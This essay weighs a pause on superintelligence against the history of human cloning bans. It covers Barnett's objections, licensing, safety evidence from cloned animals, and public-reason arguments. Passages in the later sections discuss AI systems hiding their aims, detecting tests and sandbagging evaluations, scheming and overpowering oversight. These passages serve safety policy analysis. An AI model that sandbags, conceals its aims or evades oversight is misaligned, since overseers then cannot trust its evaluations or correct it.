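Critics of an AI pause tend to emphasize the benefits that the public would have to wait for, since hardly anyone thinks a company's wish to build a superintelligence deserves the same protection as a couple's wish to have a child. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote with Scher) argued in 2023 that many economic models imply that machines able to replace human labor could make people much richer, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. He added that these machines might also speed up cures for disease and aging, and that anyone who died during a pause would miss these benefits.

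The philosopher Nick Bostrom acknowledged that delay is very bad for people now alive, but he argued that utilitarians should accept it. If humanity survives, its descendants might settle distant galaxies in immense numbers, so even a tiny improvement in the chance of survival would be worth a long wait. Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than ten million years.

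Barnett thought this argument relied on too many doubtful assumptions. It assumes, for example, that a civilization twice as large is twice as good, and that nothing would be lost if other people painlessly replaced everyone now alive. It also assumes that our descendants would build an equally valuable civilization after the delay. Barnett found this last assumption hard to reconcile with the fear that AI will not share human values. If those values are so fragile that an AI could fail to share them, a million years of cultural and biological change might destroy them too.

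If only people now alive count, a long pause could lose more lives than it saves. Suppose 8 billion people are alive, a pause reduces the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and AI would otherwise have saved 10 million lives a year. The last two figures are invented. The pause would save 80 million lives on average, but 10 million would be lost each year it lasted, so the losses would equal the gain after eight years. If the pause reduced the risk by ten percentage points, that would take eighty years.

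On these assumptions, a six-month pause would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. The harm from delay is a much better objection to a halt that lasts for decades and achieves little. That harm also depends on what the halt covers. Patients would lose less if developers could still build specialized systems for medical research.

### Would a short pause become indefinite?

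Barnett was undecided about a brief pause. He was more worried that governments would not end it, much as Elizabeth Blackburn had feared about a moratorium on research cloning. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI by law for more than ten years, with no predictable end date. Some earlier moratoria on technologies had ended quickly and others had become lasting bans. He gave two main reasons why one on AI might last.

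A pause might require developers to prove their systems safe. Barnett doubted that anyone could do this within decades, because a system could hide its intentions even when researchers examined it closely. Barnett also expected computer chips to keep improving during the pause. When it ended, developers could suddenly use all the computing power that had been off limits, and AI might advance very abruptly. A longer pause would make the expected jump bigger, which would give officials more reason to extend the pause. People who wanted to protect jobs might also campaign to keep it, whatever its original purpose.

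A long pause would be hard to enforce. Barnett compared it to abolishing tax havens, an effort that fails because any country can gain by staying out of the agreement. A country that built advanced AI while others waited might gain far more. The price of computing has halved every two or three years, so even if a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, the price could return to its original level in about a decade. Barnett thought developers might eventually train a system as capable as a human with only 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023.

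The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty sets the same limit on training. The institute saw the same difficulty, so it also wanted to monitor chips and restrict research. It and Barnett largely agree about how much control a long halt would need, but Barnett thought such a halt would probably lead to a world government with intrusive surveillance. He would have accepted one if a catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he thought the evidence fell well short. He complained that the arguments for catastrophe were abstract, and noted that GPT-4 seemed to understand ordinary morality about as well as an adult.

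His complaint is weaker now than it was in 2023. The deceptive models that the treaty's drafters cite and OpenAI's 2026 report about Astra are evidence about real systems, though they do not show that a catastrophe is imminent.

One critic replied to Barnett that people would almost certainly give up a pause before accepting totalitarian rule, so calling for a pause would add little to the risk of such rule. If so, Barnett is right that a pause would eventually fail, but it might still gain several useful years. The critic also thought most of the benefit of promoting a pause would come from something short of an indefinite one.

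Another critic, who supported a moratorium, compared it to a ban on nuclear tests that still allows laboratory work. Research would continue, and governments could permit particular kinds of AI as experts found them safe. Barnett replied that he had no objection to good rules against dangerous AI, but that a moratorium ordinarily means nobody builds the technology until it ends. They disagreed partly about what the word meant, but the critic also wanted governments to create a way to stop AI development before they needed it, because he thought waiting until then would be too late.

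A sunset clause would reduce the risk Barnett described, but legislators who feared a sudden jump in AI capabilities might renew the pause repeatedly.

### Licenses and liability instead of a halt

Opponents of a general halt often prefer to judge each use separately or to make people pay for the damage they cause. The President's Council on Bioethics considered both alternatives for cloning. An agency could decide when cloning was safe enough and which purposes were acceptable, so it might let parents replace a child who had died but refuse to let anyone copy a famous athlete. Alternatively, doctors and patients could make their own decisions, and a doctor who injured a cloned child or its mother could be sued.

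A licensing agency can revise its decisions as evidence and opinion change, whereas a legislature may find it hard to repeal a ban. Britain had licensed fertility treatment and embryo research since 1990. Its regulator did not permit reproductive cloning but allowed research on cloned embryos up to fourteen days old. The Council worried that an American agency might come to serve the industry it regulated. It also recorded the objection that elected officials, rather than regulators, should decide whether to allow a practice most of the country opposed.

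The Council doubted that the threat of lawsuits would prevent abuses. The courts' rejection of wrongful life suits adds to that doubt. A court might rule that a child whose illness was an unavoidable result of cloning could not claim damages for the procedure that gave her life.

For AI, Barnett suggested compulsory liability insurance for developers and licenses to deploy powerful systems, though he said it was hard to be confident about either without the details. Insurance could improve safety because insurers would charge careless developers more. Licensing would let the public use systems that passed inspection and keep others off the market. These measures are probably better than a halt when a system gives bad medical advice or helps a thief empty bank accounts, because the damage is limited and someone can find out who caused it.

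Liability and licensing are much less suited to the dangers that pause advocates fear most. A lawsuit requires a victim who can sue and a company that can pay, and human extinction would leave neither. A license to deploy might come too late, because a sufficiently capable system could be dangerous while its developer was still testing it. A government could instead require a license before training, but the regulator would have to judge a system that did not yet exist. If it licensed only developers who could show that their planned system would be safe, and none could, the rule would amount to a halt.

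### Who bears the risk

The physical dangers of cloning fall on the child, the women who supply the eggs and the woman who carries the pregnancy. The President's Council on Bioethics warned that each successful attempt might require several hundred eggs, and that payment might tempt poor women to take the risk. But a couple who clone a child put their neighbors in no physical danger, so Robertson could plausibly treat cloning as a private choice. Wider dangers seemed remote. *The Ethics of Human Cloning* (1998), a law review article, dismissed the fear that cloning would damage the human gene pool, calling such damage less likely than an end to hunger, poverty and war.

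The harms that people fear from advanced AI would fall mostly on those who had no part in building it. A farmer in Bolivia who has never used a chatbot would be in as much danger from an uncontrollable superintelligence as the engineers who made it. The two arguments that defended cloning against the charge of harming others do not apply to the farmer. She has not consented to the risk, as an egg donor has. She would also exist without AI, whereas a cloned child would not exist without cloning, so AI could make her worse off than she would otherwise have been.

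Someone who accepts Robertson's rule can consistently oppose a ban on cloning and support a halt on superintelligence, because the rule allows restrictions where tangible harm to others is likely. But if "likely" means more probable than not, the rule would let a company take a 10% risk of killing everyone, which very few people would accept. The larger the harm, and the less its victims have agreed to it, the lower the probability that can justify a restriction.

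The liberty argument is more useful against a halt based only on social values. Someone who finds it degrading that a machine writes better poems than she does has suffered no injury that entitles her to stop others from using it. Losing her job would be a real injury, but free societies usually allow new technologies to put people out of work and help those people in other ways. Supporters of a halt on safe superintelligence would have to show that such help could not make up for its effects on work or self-government.

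A halt also affects people who had no part in the decision. A patient who dies waiting for a drug that AI would have discovered did not consent to the pause, just as the farmer did not consent to the danger. The harm a halt would do is therefore a better argument than liberty against halting AI for safety. Under that argument, the patient and the farmer are both people whom someone else's decision may kill, and the question is which decision would kill fewer of them.

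## How much safety evidence can settle

Whether a pause would prevent more deaths than it caused depends on how dangerous the technology is, which is often what people know least about. Research can reduce their uncertainty, though some research may be too dangerous to carry out. Even people who agree about the size of a risk can disagree about whether to take it.

### Does a safety objection expire?

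In 2006 Steinbock wrote that safety arguments can support only "contingent opposition" to cloning. They depend on the current state of the science, so they cannot justify a permanent ban. The President's Council on Bioethics had reached the opposite conclusion in 2002. It called the danger "an enduring moral concern that might not be surmountable", rather than a temporary problem that better technique would solve.

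The two positions are closer than they seem. Steinbock claimed that the objection would disappear if cloning became safe. The Council could have agreed and added that cloning would never be safe, or that there was no acceptable way to find out. So they disagreed about how likely safe cloning was and about which experiments scientists may do to achieve it.

In vitro fertilization is the obvious precedent. Before doctors first tried to conceive a child this way, critics argued that it would be unethical even to find out whether the procedure was safe. The first child was born in 1978, and the procedure became common. The Council acknowledged that by 2002 many people thought the safety argument no longer mattered.

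The Council replied that the healthy babies did not prove that the first attempts had been ethical. This is right, since a doctor who takes an unjustified risk with a child has acted wrongly even if the child turns out healthy. But this criticism applies only to the doctors who made the first attempts. It gives nobody a reason to refuse in vitro fertilization today, when doctors know far more about its effects. Likewise, if somebody wrongly cloned a few hundred children and they all grew up healthy, the safety objection to cloning would no longer hold.

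The Council also argued that cloning is a different kind of procedure from in vitro fertilization. When an egg and a sperm meet in a dish, they start a process that evolution has refined over millions of years. In cloning, the egg has to reprogram the genes of a specialized cell so that they can direct the growth of a whole body. Steinbock answered that this difference does not show that cloning can never be safe. Her answer counters the claim that the danger is permanent, but the difference was still a good reason to expect more trouble with cloning than with in vitro fertilization, and scientists have had more.

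The precedent is also less reassuring than it appears. The Council noted that researchers had done surprisingly little systematic study of children conceived by in vitro fertilization, and cited a 2002 study suggesting a higher risk of major birth defects. Steinbock quotes a later estimate by Philip Peters, who wrote a book on the subject, that the risk is roughly twice as high as in natural conception. The objection faded before anyone had studied the risks carefully. When researchers did find some extra risk, hardly anybody called for a halt, because people had become used to the procedure and thought the risk was worth taking.

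### Cloned animals since Dolly

People often misread the figure of one success in 277 attempts. The 277 refers to eggs into which the Roslin scientists had transferred nuclei, but a 2001 congressional report claimed that the experiments produced "277 stillborn, miscarried or dead sheep". According to the law professor Kerry Lynn Macintosh, whom Steinbock cites, the transfers from adult cells led to no miscarriages or deformed lambs. Some of the group's other experiments, with embryonic and fetal cells, did end in miscarriages.

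*Towards Practical Conservation Cloning* (Novak, Brand and colleagues, 2025) gives Dolly's success rate as either 0.36% (one in 277) or 3.4% (about one in 29). The higher rate counts only the embryos that the scientists placed in a ewe. Most scientists now calculate success this way, as live births per transferred embryo.

In the data the Council had on six species in 2002, more than 89% of transferred embryos failed to reach birth, and many of the animals born had abnormalities or developed them later. In 2004 a team at the University of Pittsburgh transferred 135 cloned monkey embryos into 25 females, but no pregnancy lasted more than a month.

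*Embryo-Engineered Nonhuman Primate Models* dates the first two monkeys cloned from body cells to 2018. Both were cynomolgus macaques, a common laboratory species. In *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (2019), Liu, Cai and colleagues produced five more from 325 embryos.

Rhesus macaques proved harder to clone. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, transferred 484 cloned embryos into 96 females and got one live birth, and that monkey died within a day. They found abnormal placentas in cloned monkeys, so they tried giving the clones a normal one. They took the inner cells of a cloned embryo, which grow into the body, and injected them into the outer shell of an embryo made with egg and sperm, which grows into most of the placenta. Eleven of these combined embryos produced one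 healthy male, who was more than two years old when they wrote.

| Year reported | Animals | Outcome | Live births per transferred embryo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Sheep (Dolly) | 1 healthy lamb | 3.4% |
| 2002 | Six mammal species together | Many survivors abnormal | Under 11% |
| 2018 | Cynomolgus macaques | 2 monkeys | 2.5% |
| 2019 | Cynomolgus macaques, gene-edited | 5 monkeys from 325 embryos | 1.5% |
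| 2024 | Rhesus macaques, usual method | 1 birth from 484 embryos, dead within a day | 0.2% |
| 2024 | Rhesus macaques, replaced placenta | 1 healthy monkey from 11 embryos | 9% |
| 2026 | Cattle, from a 16-year-old bull | At most 4 calves from 50 embryos | At most 8% |

The cattle figures in the last row come from Global Times' *China clones calves from 16-year-old Bull* (2026). Ten of forty cows became pregnant, and six of those ten lost the pregnancy. Two healthy calves had been born when the report appeared, and two cows were still pregnant.

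The table does not show steady progress. Scientists can now clone monkeys, which they could not do in 2002, but the usual method succeeds less often in monkeys than it did in other mammals then. Novak and colleagues give an average success rate of less than 1% to 3% across published work, although the best experiments with mice and cattle have reached about 23%. The 9% for rhesus macaques comes from a single birth, one success in eleven, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to about 41%.

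The outlook is better for clones that survive their first weeks. Novak and colleagues, who advocate cloning for conservation, say that such clones of domestic animals can expect a normal lifespan. In 2002 the Council had pointed to Dolly's early arthritis, and some scientists feared that clones were born biologically old. That objection largely no longer holds, because four later ewes cloned from the same cells lived longer than Dolly, and only one developed arthritis, in a milder form.

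Later evidence can also undermine reassuring findings, as a study of cloned mice shows. *Mouse study shows repeated cloning causes grave genetic mutations* (The Sunday Times, 2026) reports that Teruhiko Wakayama's team in Japan cloned a mouse in 2005, then cloned the clone, and continued for twenty years. In 2013, after 25 healthy generations, the team concluded that this could probably go on indefinitely, but they had not examined the animals' DNA. When they did, they found that cloned mice acquired mutations at three times the rate of mice born from mating.

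The damage then began to affect survival. According to The Straits Times' *Mammals cannot be cloned infinitely, mice study discovers*, the team's success rate, once above 15%, fell to 0.6% by the 57th generation. All the mice in the 58th died soon after birth. Novak and colleagues had cited the result from the first 25 generations as good news a year earlier.

The mouse-cloning study shows that scientists can observe hundreds of apparently healthy animals and miss something important. It does not show that a cloned child would be ill, because even the 57th generation of mice seemed healthy and nobody proposes cloning people for 58 successive generations.

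Steinbock was willing to drop the safety objection once cloning other mammals, especially primates, became about as safe as existing fertility treatments. Twenty years later, that has not happened. The objection is contingent, as she said, but it has lasted much longer than the three to five years the 1997 commission proposed for its sunset clause.

### Could anyone ethically find out whether cloning is safe?

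The Council based its claim that the danger would endure on an ethical argument as well as on the poor results in animals. It argued that anyone who tries a new way of having children is experimenting on a child, who faces the greatest risk and cannot consent to it. The first attempt would therefore be ethical only if the risk to the child were extremely low, arguably no higher than in ordinary conception. Animal experiments, even successful ones in monkeys, could not establish this, because the same technique works much better in some species than in others. The only direct evidence would come from cloning people, so the Council concluded that there "seems to be no ethical way" to discover whether cloning can become safe.

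The later work on monkeys supports the point about species. The method that produced healthy cynomolgus macaques produced no surviving rhesus macaques, although the two species are closely related. But differences between species can also make a technique safer in humans than in animals. Like cloned calves and lambs, those conceived by in vitro fertilization tend to grow dangerously large in the womb, whereas human babies conceived that way tend to be small.

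Scientists could get some human evidence without a pregnancy by studying cloned embryos in the laboratory. This would help, but the rhesus experiments suggest that it would make cloning look safer than it is. In one test, 10 of 21 cloned embryos developed far enough to be transferred, not far below the rate for ordinary embryos, but most of the embryos that implanted later died in the womb.

Establishing safety would also take a lot of evidence. Suppose scientists want to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of cloned monkeys have a serious defect. They would need at least 59 healthy births in a row, since 0.95<sup>59</sup> is just under 0.05. At the success rate Liu and colleagues achieved, that would take about 3,800 embryos and 770 surrogate mothers. The scientists would then have to wait decades to learn whether the monkeys aged normally, and the results still wouldn't establish that cloning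 is safe in humans.

Steinbock called the Council's conclusion startling. She asked why, if every human trial of cloning is an unjustifiable experiment, the same is not true of all research on assisted reproduction. The Council had a partial answer. Doctors normally justify moving from animal to human trials on the grounds that the patient may benefit or has agreed to the risk, and neither applies to a cloned child. But the same was true of the first child conceived by in vitro fertilization. The Council seems to have noticed this, because it left open whether the doctors in that case had acted unethically.

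The Council's position is consistent, but it would probably have stopped in vitro fertilization too. Anyone who is glad that IVF exists has to reject the Council's rule or admit to being glad that someone broke it. Steinbock could accept a more modest rule that requires very good results in primates before anyone tries cloning in humans. She raised the case of chimpanzees cloned with less than a 5% risk of serious defects, and saw no reason why cloning, unlike every other new technique, could never be safe enough to try.

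In practice, if careful scientists refuse to do the experiment, any evidence will come from less careful people. The company Clonaid claimed thirteen cloned babies by December 2005 but had substantiated none of them when Steinbock wrote. Hwang Woo Suk, a respected South Korean scientist, claimed only to have cloned human embryos, and he fabricated his evidence. A government that waited for a rogue clinic to settle the question would have little reason to believe the clinic's results.

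### Testing a system that does not exist yet

People who want to halt superintelligence similarly argue that the decisive test of whether one is safe would be to build it and see what it does, but building one is what they want to prevent.

The argument appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs it in four parts. First, developers can reach superintelligence with current techniques. Second, they cannot fully specify or inspect the goals such a system acquires in training, so it will not be aligned with human survival. Third, it will be able to overpower human oversight. Fourth, the first lethal failure is final, because nobody can learn from extinction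 and try again, and the system will hide its aims until it is too late to stop it.

The last part makes the problem worse than it is for cloning, where a disastrous first attempt would at least warn everyone else to stop. Sequencing the DNA of Wakayama's mice was also enough to find damage that nobody had noticed, but a system that understood it was being examined might hide its flaws by behaving well.

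Barrett and colleagues sort systems by how well anyone can check a claim about their safety. If a machine is simple enough to test thoroughly, engineers can check the claim directly. If a system exists but meets too many different situations to test them all, they can check the claim only in part. If a system does not exist but is of a familiar kind, regulators have to judge it by its predecessors, its components and well-established theory, as they routinely do when they license new designs for dangerous equipment. If nothing like the system has ever existed, people can only examine the quality of the argument for its safety. Barrett and colleagues put superintelligence in this last group.

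A cloned child would count as a familiar kind of system, because scientists have cloned many mammals and understand a good deal about how embryos develop. So the Council's claim that no evidence from animals could ever be enough seems too strong. The corresponding claim about superintelligence is more plausible, since there is nothing comparable to study, but it depends on superintelligence being unprecedented. Someone who expects it to arrive through many small improvements may think each model is good evidence about the next. Barrett and colleagues likewise recommend developing systems in stages, so that people can learn from each one before building the next. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument implies that this could fail at the worst moment, because a system too weak to defeat humans would have good reason to seem harmless.

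In 2026 developers could only partly test the models they had. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but a test in which it does nothing dangerous is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have asked the wrong questions. Once a model passes nearly all the questions, its score also no longer shows how much more it could do, which is roughly what happened with Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge.

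A model may also detect that it is being tested. Barrett and colleagues cite evidence that current models have situational awareness, meaning that they can work out facts about the circumstances they are running in. Such a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. The testers would then wrongly conclude that it lacks those abilities.

Developers try to draw the evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a published safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 was unable to scheme, that is, to pursue its own aims in secret. Barrett and colleagues examined whether a hypothetical robotics company could rely on this argument if it wanted the model to write code for robots that work beside people. They found serious objections that they could not answer.

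They then limited the model to writing code for the company's product developers and added safeguards around it. They also changed the company's decision from whether to deploy the model to whether to pay for better safeguards and more evidence first. This is a sensible use of a safety case, since the exercise revealed what the company did not know. However, the exercise was a role-play about an invented company, and the team had no real evidence that the added safeguards worked.

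The participants worried that if models can sandbag, or if nobody has imagined the right kind of failure, the company might keep paying for more evidence forever. At some point it would have to choose while still uncertain. This problem applies well beyond the exercise.

The argument about superintelligence covers only systems built with current techniques. Barrett and colleagues point out that this leaves out other ways of training AI that might be safer, and they doubt that anyone could dismiss every serious objection to the argument. So even this opposition is contingent in Steinbock's sense, because it would end if researchers found a method whose safety they could establish before using it at full strength. Nobody knows whether such a method exists.

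### How safe is safe enough?

Scientists can estimate a risk by finding out how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, but they have no special authority to decide for other people whether the risk is worth taking.

Some biologists wrote in 2002 that nobody should try to clone a person until the danger of having a disabled child had been eliminated. Steinbock points out that nobody can eliminate that danger from any kind of reproduction. About 2% to 3% of all babies have a medically significant birth defect, and she uses a figure of about 5% for babies conceived with current fertility treatments. Whether a new technique is judged safe enough can therefore depend on what it is compared with.

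Suppose research on primates convinces everyone that 4% of cloned children would have a serious defect. A pediatrician compares this figure with natural conception. In a thousand births, cloning would produce 40 children with serious defects instead of 20 to 30, and she thinks no parent should choose a method that adds to the ordinary risks of being born. A fertility doctor compares the same figure with the treatments he already offers, which produce about 50 in a thousand, and concludes that cloning is safe enough to try.

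The pediatrician and the fertility doctor disagree about how safe a child's start must be, which another experiment could not settle. The pediatrician thinks parents owe a child a start at least as safe as other children get. The fertility doctor thinks it is enough to meet the standard that society already accepts for infertile couples. Steinbock agrees with the fertility doctor, arguing that nobody seriously calls in vitro fertilization unethical. The pediatrician could answer that people accepted in vitro fertilization before they knew its risks, and that being lenient then does not oblige them to be lenient again.

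A couple who both carry the gene for an inherited disease such as Tay-Sachs might make a third comparison. Each child they conceive naturally has a 25% risk of the disease, so a 4% risk from cloning could look like an improvement. But it might not look like one if they compared cloning with using a donor's sperm.

People also have to decide whose risk they are measuring, because different figures from the Dolly experiment matter to different people. A woman thinking of donating eggs would care that the scientists used 277 of them. A woman thinking of carrying a clone would care more that only about one transferred embryo in 29 led to a birth. Someone concerned for the child would ask how many of the clones born were healthy, and the only lamb born in that experiment was healthy. A person who believes that an embryo has the moral status of a child would count each embryo that died as a death.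 That person would also regard the new rhesus technique as worse than the old one in one respect, because it uses up a second embryo to supply the placenta.

A pause for safety therefore always involves value judgments, but evidence can still settle some questions. Macintosh calculated that 77% of cloned animals born alive were healthy, and found this surprisingly good. Steinbock thought a 23% rate of defects was plainly unacceptable, and so would the pediatrician and the fertility doctor. The choice between the pediatrician's standard and the fertility doctor's matters only if the risk falls between about 3% and 5%. When the risk is far above every standard that people seriously defend, as it was for cloning in 1997 and still is, they can agree to wait without first agreeing on how much risk is acceptable.

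Superintelligence is harder on both counts, because experts' estimates of the chance of extinction differ enormously and there is no accepted figure to compare them with. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty to halt superintelligence, compared the danger with that of nuclear power. Someone else might compare it with the chance that humanity will destroy itself without AI, perhaps in a nuclear war, and accept a larger risk from AI if AI would make that outcome less likely. Barrett and colleagues expect a decision this serious to require the kind of confidence people have in aviation, which engineers achieved only through enormous investment in theory, layered protection and the study of past failures. Developers of superintelligence could not study many catastrophic failures.

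### When safety is a cover for moral aversion

Macintosh suspected that safety was not the main reason for opposition to cloning, though safety is a respectable reason to give. A legislator can avoid an argument about his religion by citing the deaths of cloned lambs rather than his own disgust.

The congressional report's mistake about the 277 sheep, which came from counting eggs as dead animals, may have been carelessness, though it might seem to support her suspicion. Lee Silver, a biologist who had written in favor of cloning, complained about the response to a 2002 paper in *Science* that reported that over 90% of newborn cloned mice were normal. He said that "Dolly sneezes" and it makes the front page, but nobody wanted to hear that clones were healthy. He had a point, although newspapers prefer bad news about most subjects.

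How people respond when the facts change would be better evidence of their reasons. Someone who opposes cloning because it produces deformed animals should become less opposed as more clones are born healthy. If he asks for healthy cloned monkeys, gets them, and then asks for healthy chimpanzees without explaining why monkeys were not enough, he probably has another reason. The fairest way to find out is to ask him beforehand what result would change his mind and write down the answer.

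One can also ask whether he applies the same standard to techniques he likes. A person who would forbid cloning at a 4% risk of defects but accepts fertility treatments at 5% needs to explain the difference. There may be a good explanation, since doctors have watched children conceived by in vitro fertilization grow up and are less likely to be surprised by problems that appear late, as they did in the mice. But if he would still object to cloning after decades of good results, the danger was not his main concern.

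People may have motives other than moral aversion for emphasizing safety. Steinbock suspected that some supporters of research cloning condemned reproductive cloning so strongly partly for political reasons, to protect work they considered much more important. In 2001, Rudolf Jaenisch and Ian Wilmut, who had helped create Dolly, openly voiced a similar concern, warning that public reaction to failed attempts to clone people could hinder research on embryonic stem cells. They also had strong scientific evidence that such attempts would fail.

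The Council gave its moral reasons openly and at length, so the charge of using safety as a cover does not fit it very well. But it also held that no result in animals could ever justify a first human trial. Further safety research cannot resolve a disagreement with people who say that no evidence they would allow anyone to gather could change their minds. They would do better to argue about what may be done to a child who cannot consent.

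## Whether a divided society may ban a technology on moral grounds

People can argue for years about what may be done to a child who cannot consent, and still disagree. If most citizens think cloning would wrong such a child, they have the votes to ban it. But a majority vote doesn't settle whether the ban is fair to the people they failed to persuade, who would also have to obey it.

### Reasons that everyone could accept

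Much of the modern debate goes back to the philosopher John Rawls's 1993 book *Political Liberalism*. Rawls expected that citizens of a free country would always disagree about religion and philosophy. He thought that when they make fundamental laws, they owe one another reasons that those who disagree with them on such matters could reasonably accept. He called this way of arguing public reason. A legislator who believes that cloning offends God may vote against it, but she should also be able to defend her vote to an atheist, for example by showing that cloned children would suffer.

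Public reason favors safety arguments because people of nearly every faith, and of none, already think it wrong to endanger a child. But an atheist has no reason to accept the objection that cloning is a sin of pride, and a Buddhist may not recognize it.

The lawyer and theologian Cathleen Kaveny (2004), in *Rhetoric, Public Reason and Bioethics*, points out that public reason is supposed to be a moral duty and that nobody proposes to enforce it by law. She also thinks Rawls applied it badly, by judging people's conclusions instead of their arguments. He suggested that people who would forbid abortion in the first three months of pregnancy were violating public reason, and later made a similar claim about arguments against gay marriage. Used that way, she writes, public reason is "no more than a thin veil for politically motivated censorship". If she is right, nobody can say that a ban on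 safe cloning would be illegitimate without first examining the arguments for it.

Kaveny offers the 2002 report of the President's Council on Bioethics as an example of how to argue for such a ban. Several members were well known for their religious commitments, but the Council made no specifically religious argument. It also went beyond harms and rights. It wrote that parents should receive children as gifts, and it contrasted begetting a child with making one, using language with a long history in both scripture and secular literature. The Council later published an anthology that included the Bible, *Peter Pan* and *War and Peace*. Kaveny borrows from the theologian David Tracy the idea that a classic belongs to one time and place but can still move readers far from it. Similarly, an argument can come from one tradition and be open to everybody.

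But an atheist may understand why someone thinks of a child as a gift and still deny that this entitles the state to imprison a doctor. Rawls asked for reasons that others could reasonably accept, and whether the Council's argument meets that standard depends on how one reads "could". If a reason fails whenever some reasonable person rejects it, hardly any law on a disputed subject could be justified. If it is enough that a reasonable person of another faith might come to accept the reason, the Council's argument probably meets the standard, and so would many other moral arguments.

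### Safety and liberty are values too

People who want to ban a technology on moral grounds can reply that a rule favoring safety is not neutral, because it rests on the view that the state should protect people from physical injury but not from injury to their dignity.

Kaveny makes a version of this reply. She thinks the 1997 commission tacitly relied on a theory of law like Joel Feinberg's. Feinberg, the philosopher who wrote of a child's right to an open future, held that the criminal law should not forbid an act merely because it corrupts someone's character or because many such acts together would make society morally worse. Many thoughtful people disagree, including some who care about liberty as much as he did.

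Kaveny draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought that people can direct their own lives only if they have the mental ability to make choices and carry them out, freedom from coercion and manipulation, and a range of worthwhile options. She argues that cloning threatens the last two conditions even if it is physically safe, so a society that values liberty could forbid it. The danger of manipulation is fairly easy to see, since parents who chose a musician's genome may be slow to let the child give up the violin. It is less clear how cloning would reduce anyone's worthwhile options. Ambitious parents also manipulate children they conceived in the ordinary way, and the law does not stop them from having children. Still, Kaveny shows that valuing liberty does not by itself settle whether cloning should be legal.

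A second reply is that leaving a practice legal also takes a side. People who object to cloning object to others doing it, so being free not to clone anyone themselves doesn't resolve their objection. Similarly, a man who believes his neighbor mistreats her dog still has a complaint after being told that he need not mistreat his own.

Defenders of public reason can answer that permitting something still differs from forbidding it, because legal cloning lets both sides live by their own beliefs, while a ban lets only one side do so. This is true of the parents, but it leaves out the child, and the dispute is about whether cloning wrongs the child. The answer fails for superintelligence, because someone who refuses to use it would still have to live in a world that contains it.

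### The commission's rule for limiting a private choice

The National Bioethics Advisory Commission wrote in 1997 that the government may limit people's choices about reproduction only when the benefits of prohibition to society "clearly outweigh" the value of leaving such personal decisions private. Under this standard, the couple keeps the choice if the considerations on each side are about equal.

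Two of its witnesses disagreed about where the burden of proof should lie. Ruth Macklin said that the lack of any great benefit from cloning was no reason to prohibit it unless considerable harm was also likely. The theologian Nancy Duff wanted research to go ahead only if someone could make a compelling case for its benefits. Since there was little good evidence of harm or benefit, Macklin's rule would have permitted the research and Duff's would have stopped it.

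The National Bioethics Advisory Commission turned to the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson for more detailed guidance. They hold that a moral argument can justify limiting liberty if it convincingly shows that an act is wrong, if the wrong is serious enough to be a public matter, and if banning the act would not do more harm than the act itself. The argument may appeal to fundamental social values without identifying a particular harm. The commission thought the moral objections to cloning might meet the first two conditions, so it spent more time on the third.

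The commission considered a couple whose child will die without a bone marrow transplant and who have no suitable donor. They might clone the child, and the new baby could safely donate the marrow. If all went well, the couple would have two healthy children. The commission thought this was probably the best case anyone could make for cloning a person. But a law that allowed cloning for good reasons and forbade it for bad ones would require officials to question couples about their motives, and some couples would lie.

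The commission did not find such cases compelling enough to justify cloning, and it rejected the objection that the feared harms were too speculative to support a ban. Kaveny's comparison with Feinberg seems a little too simple, because the commission left more room for a moral ban than he would have. She is right, though, that its rule makes such a ban difficult, because it is hard to show that the benefits clearly outweigh the drawbacks when the main benefit is that people go on thinking of children in a certain way.

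The rule is demanding because few choices are as private as having a child. By the same reasoning, a weaker moral argument could justify stopping a company from training a more powerful AI model, since that choice is less private.

### The religious testimony of 1997

Catholic, Protestant, Jewish and Muslim scholars testified before the commission on 13 and 14 March 1997, less than three weeks after the news about Dolly. Campbell's *Religious Perspectives on Human Cloning*, a paper the commission requested, surveyed those faiths and also Buddhism, Hinduism, Native American traditions and African-American churches.

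The National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Religious Perspectives* gives three reasons why a government body wanted to hear from theologians. Religious traditions shape how many citizens respond to new medicine. Some religious arguments also rest on ideas that outsiders share, such as human nature or the good of families, and the commission wanted to identify those arguments. It also thought that a policy that aroused strong and lasting moral opposition might fail in practice.

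The testimony showed that religious thinkers disagreed with one another, often within the same faith. Two Protestants had taken opposite sides decades earlier. Joseph Fletcher preferred cloning to the "genetic roulette" of sex because it would be a deliberate choice, which he thought was distinctively human. Paul Ramsey thought cloning would separate having children from the love between their parents and express the sin of pride. Ramsey also warned against playing God, but another Protestant, Allen Verhey, found that warning too indiscriminate to guide anyone. Sheikh Fadlallah, a Shi'ite jurist, remarked that the discovery had happened "because God allowed it".

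Rabbi Moshe Tendler, who also taught biology, urged the panel not to recommend a ban on cloning research, according to The NIH Catalyst (1997). He said people have a duty to be constructive in the world and that governments had sometimes blocked research that could have helped humanity. To ban cloning on religious grounds, Congress would have had to choose which religion to follow, and then which of its theologians.

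The National Bioethics Advisory Commission made more use of the arguments that people outside a faith could follow. Its chapter on ethics, which set out to rely on principles not tied to any one faith, quotes several religious witnesses, including two whose arguments a person could accept without believing in God. Gilbert Meilaender, a Protestant theologian, told the commission that children begin with "a kind of genetic independence" from their parents, because they are not a copy of either one, and that this reminds parents to let them grow up. Lisa Cahill, a Catholic theologian, warned that too much attention to personal choice makes it hard for people to discuss what a good society would be like.

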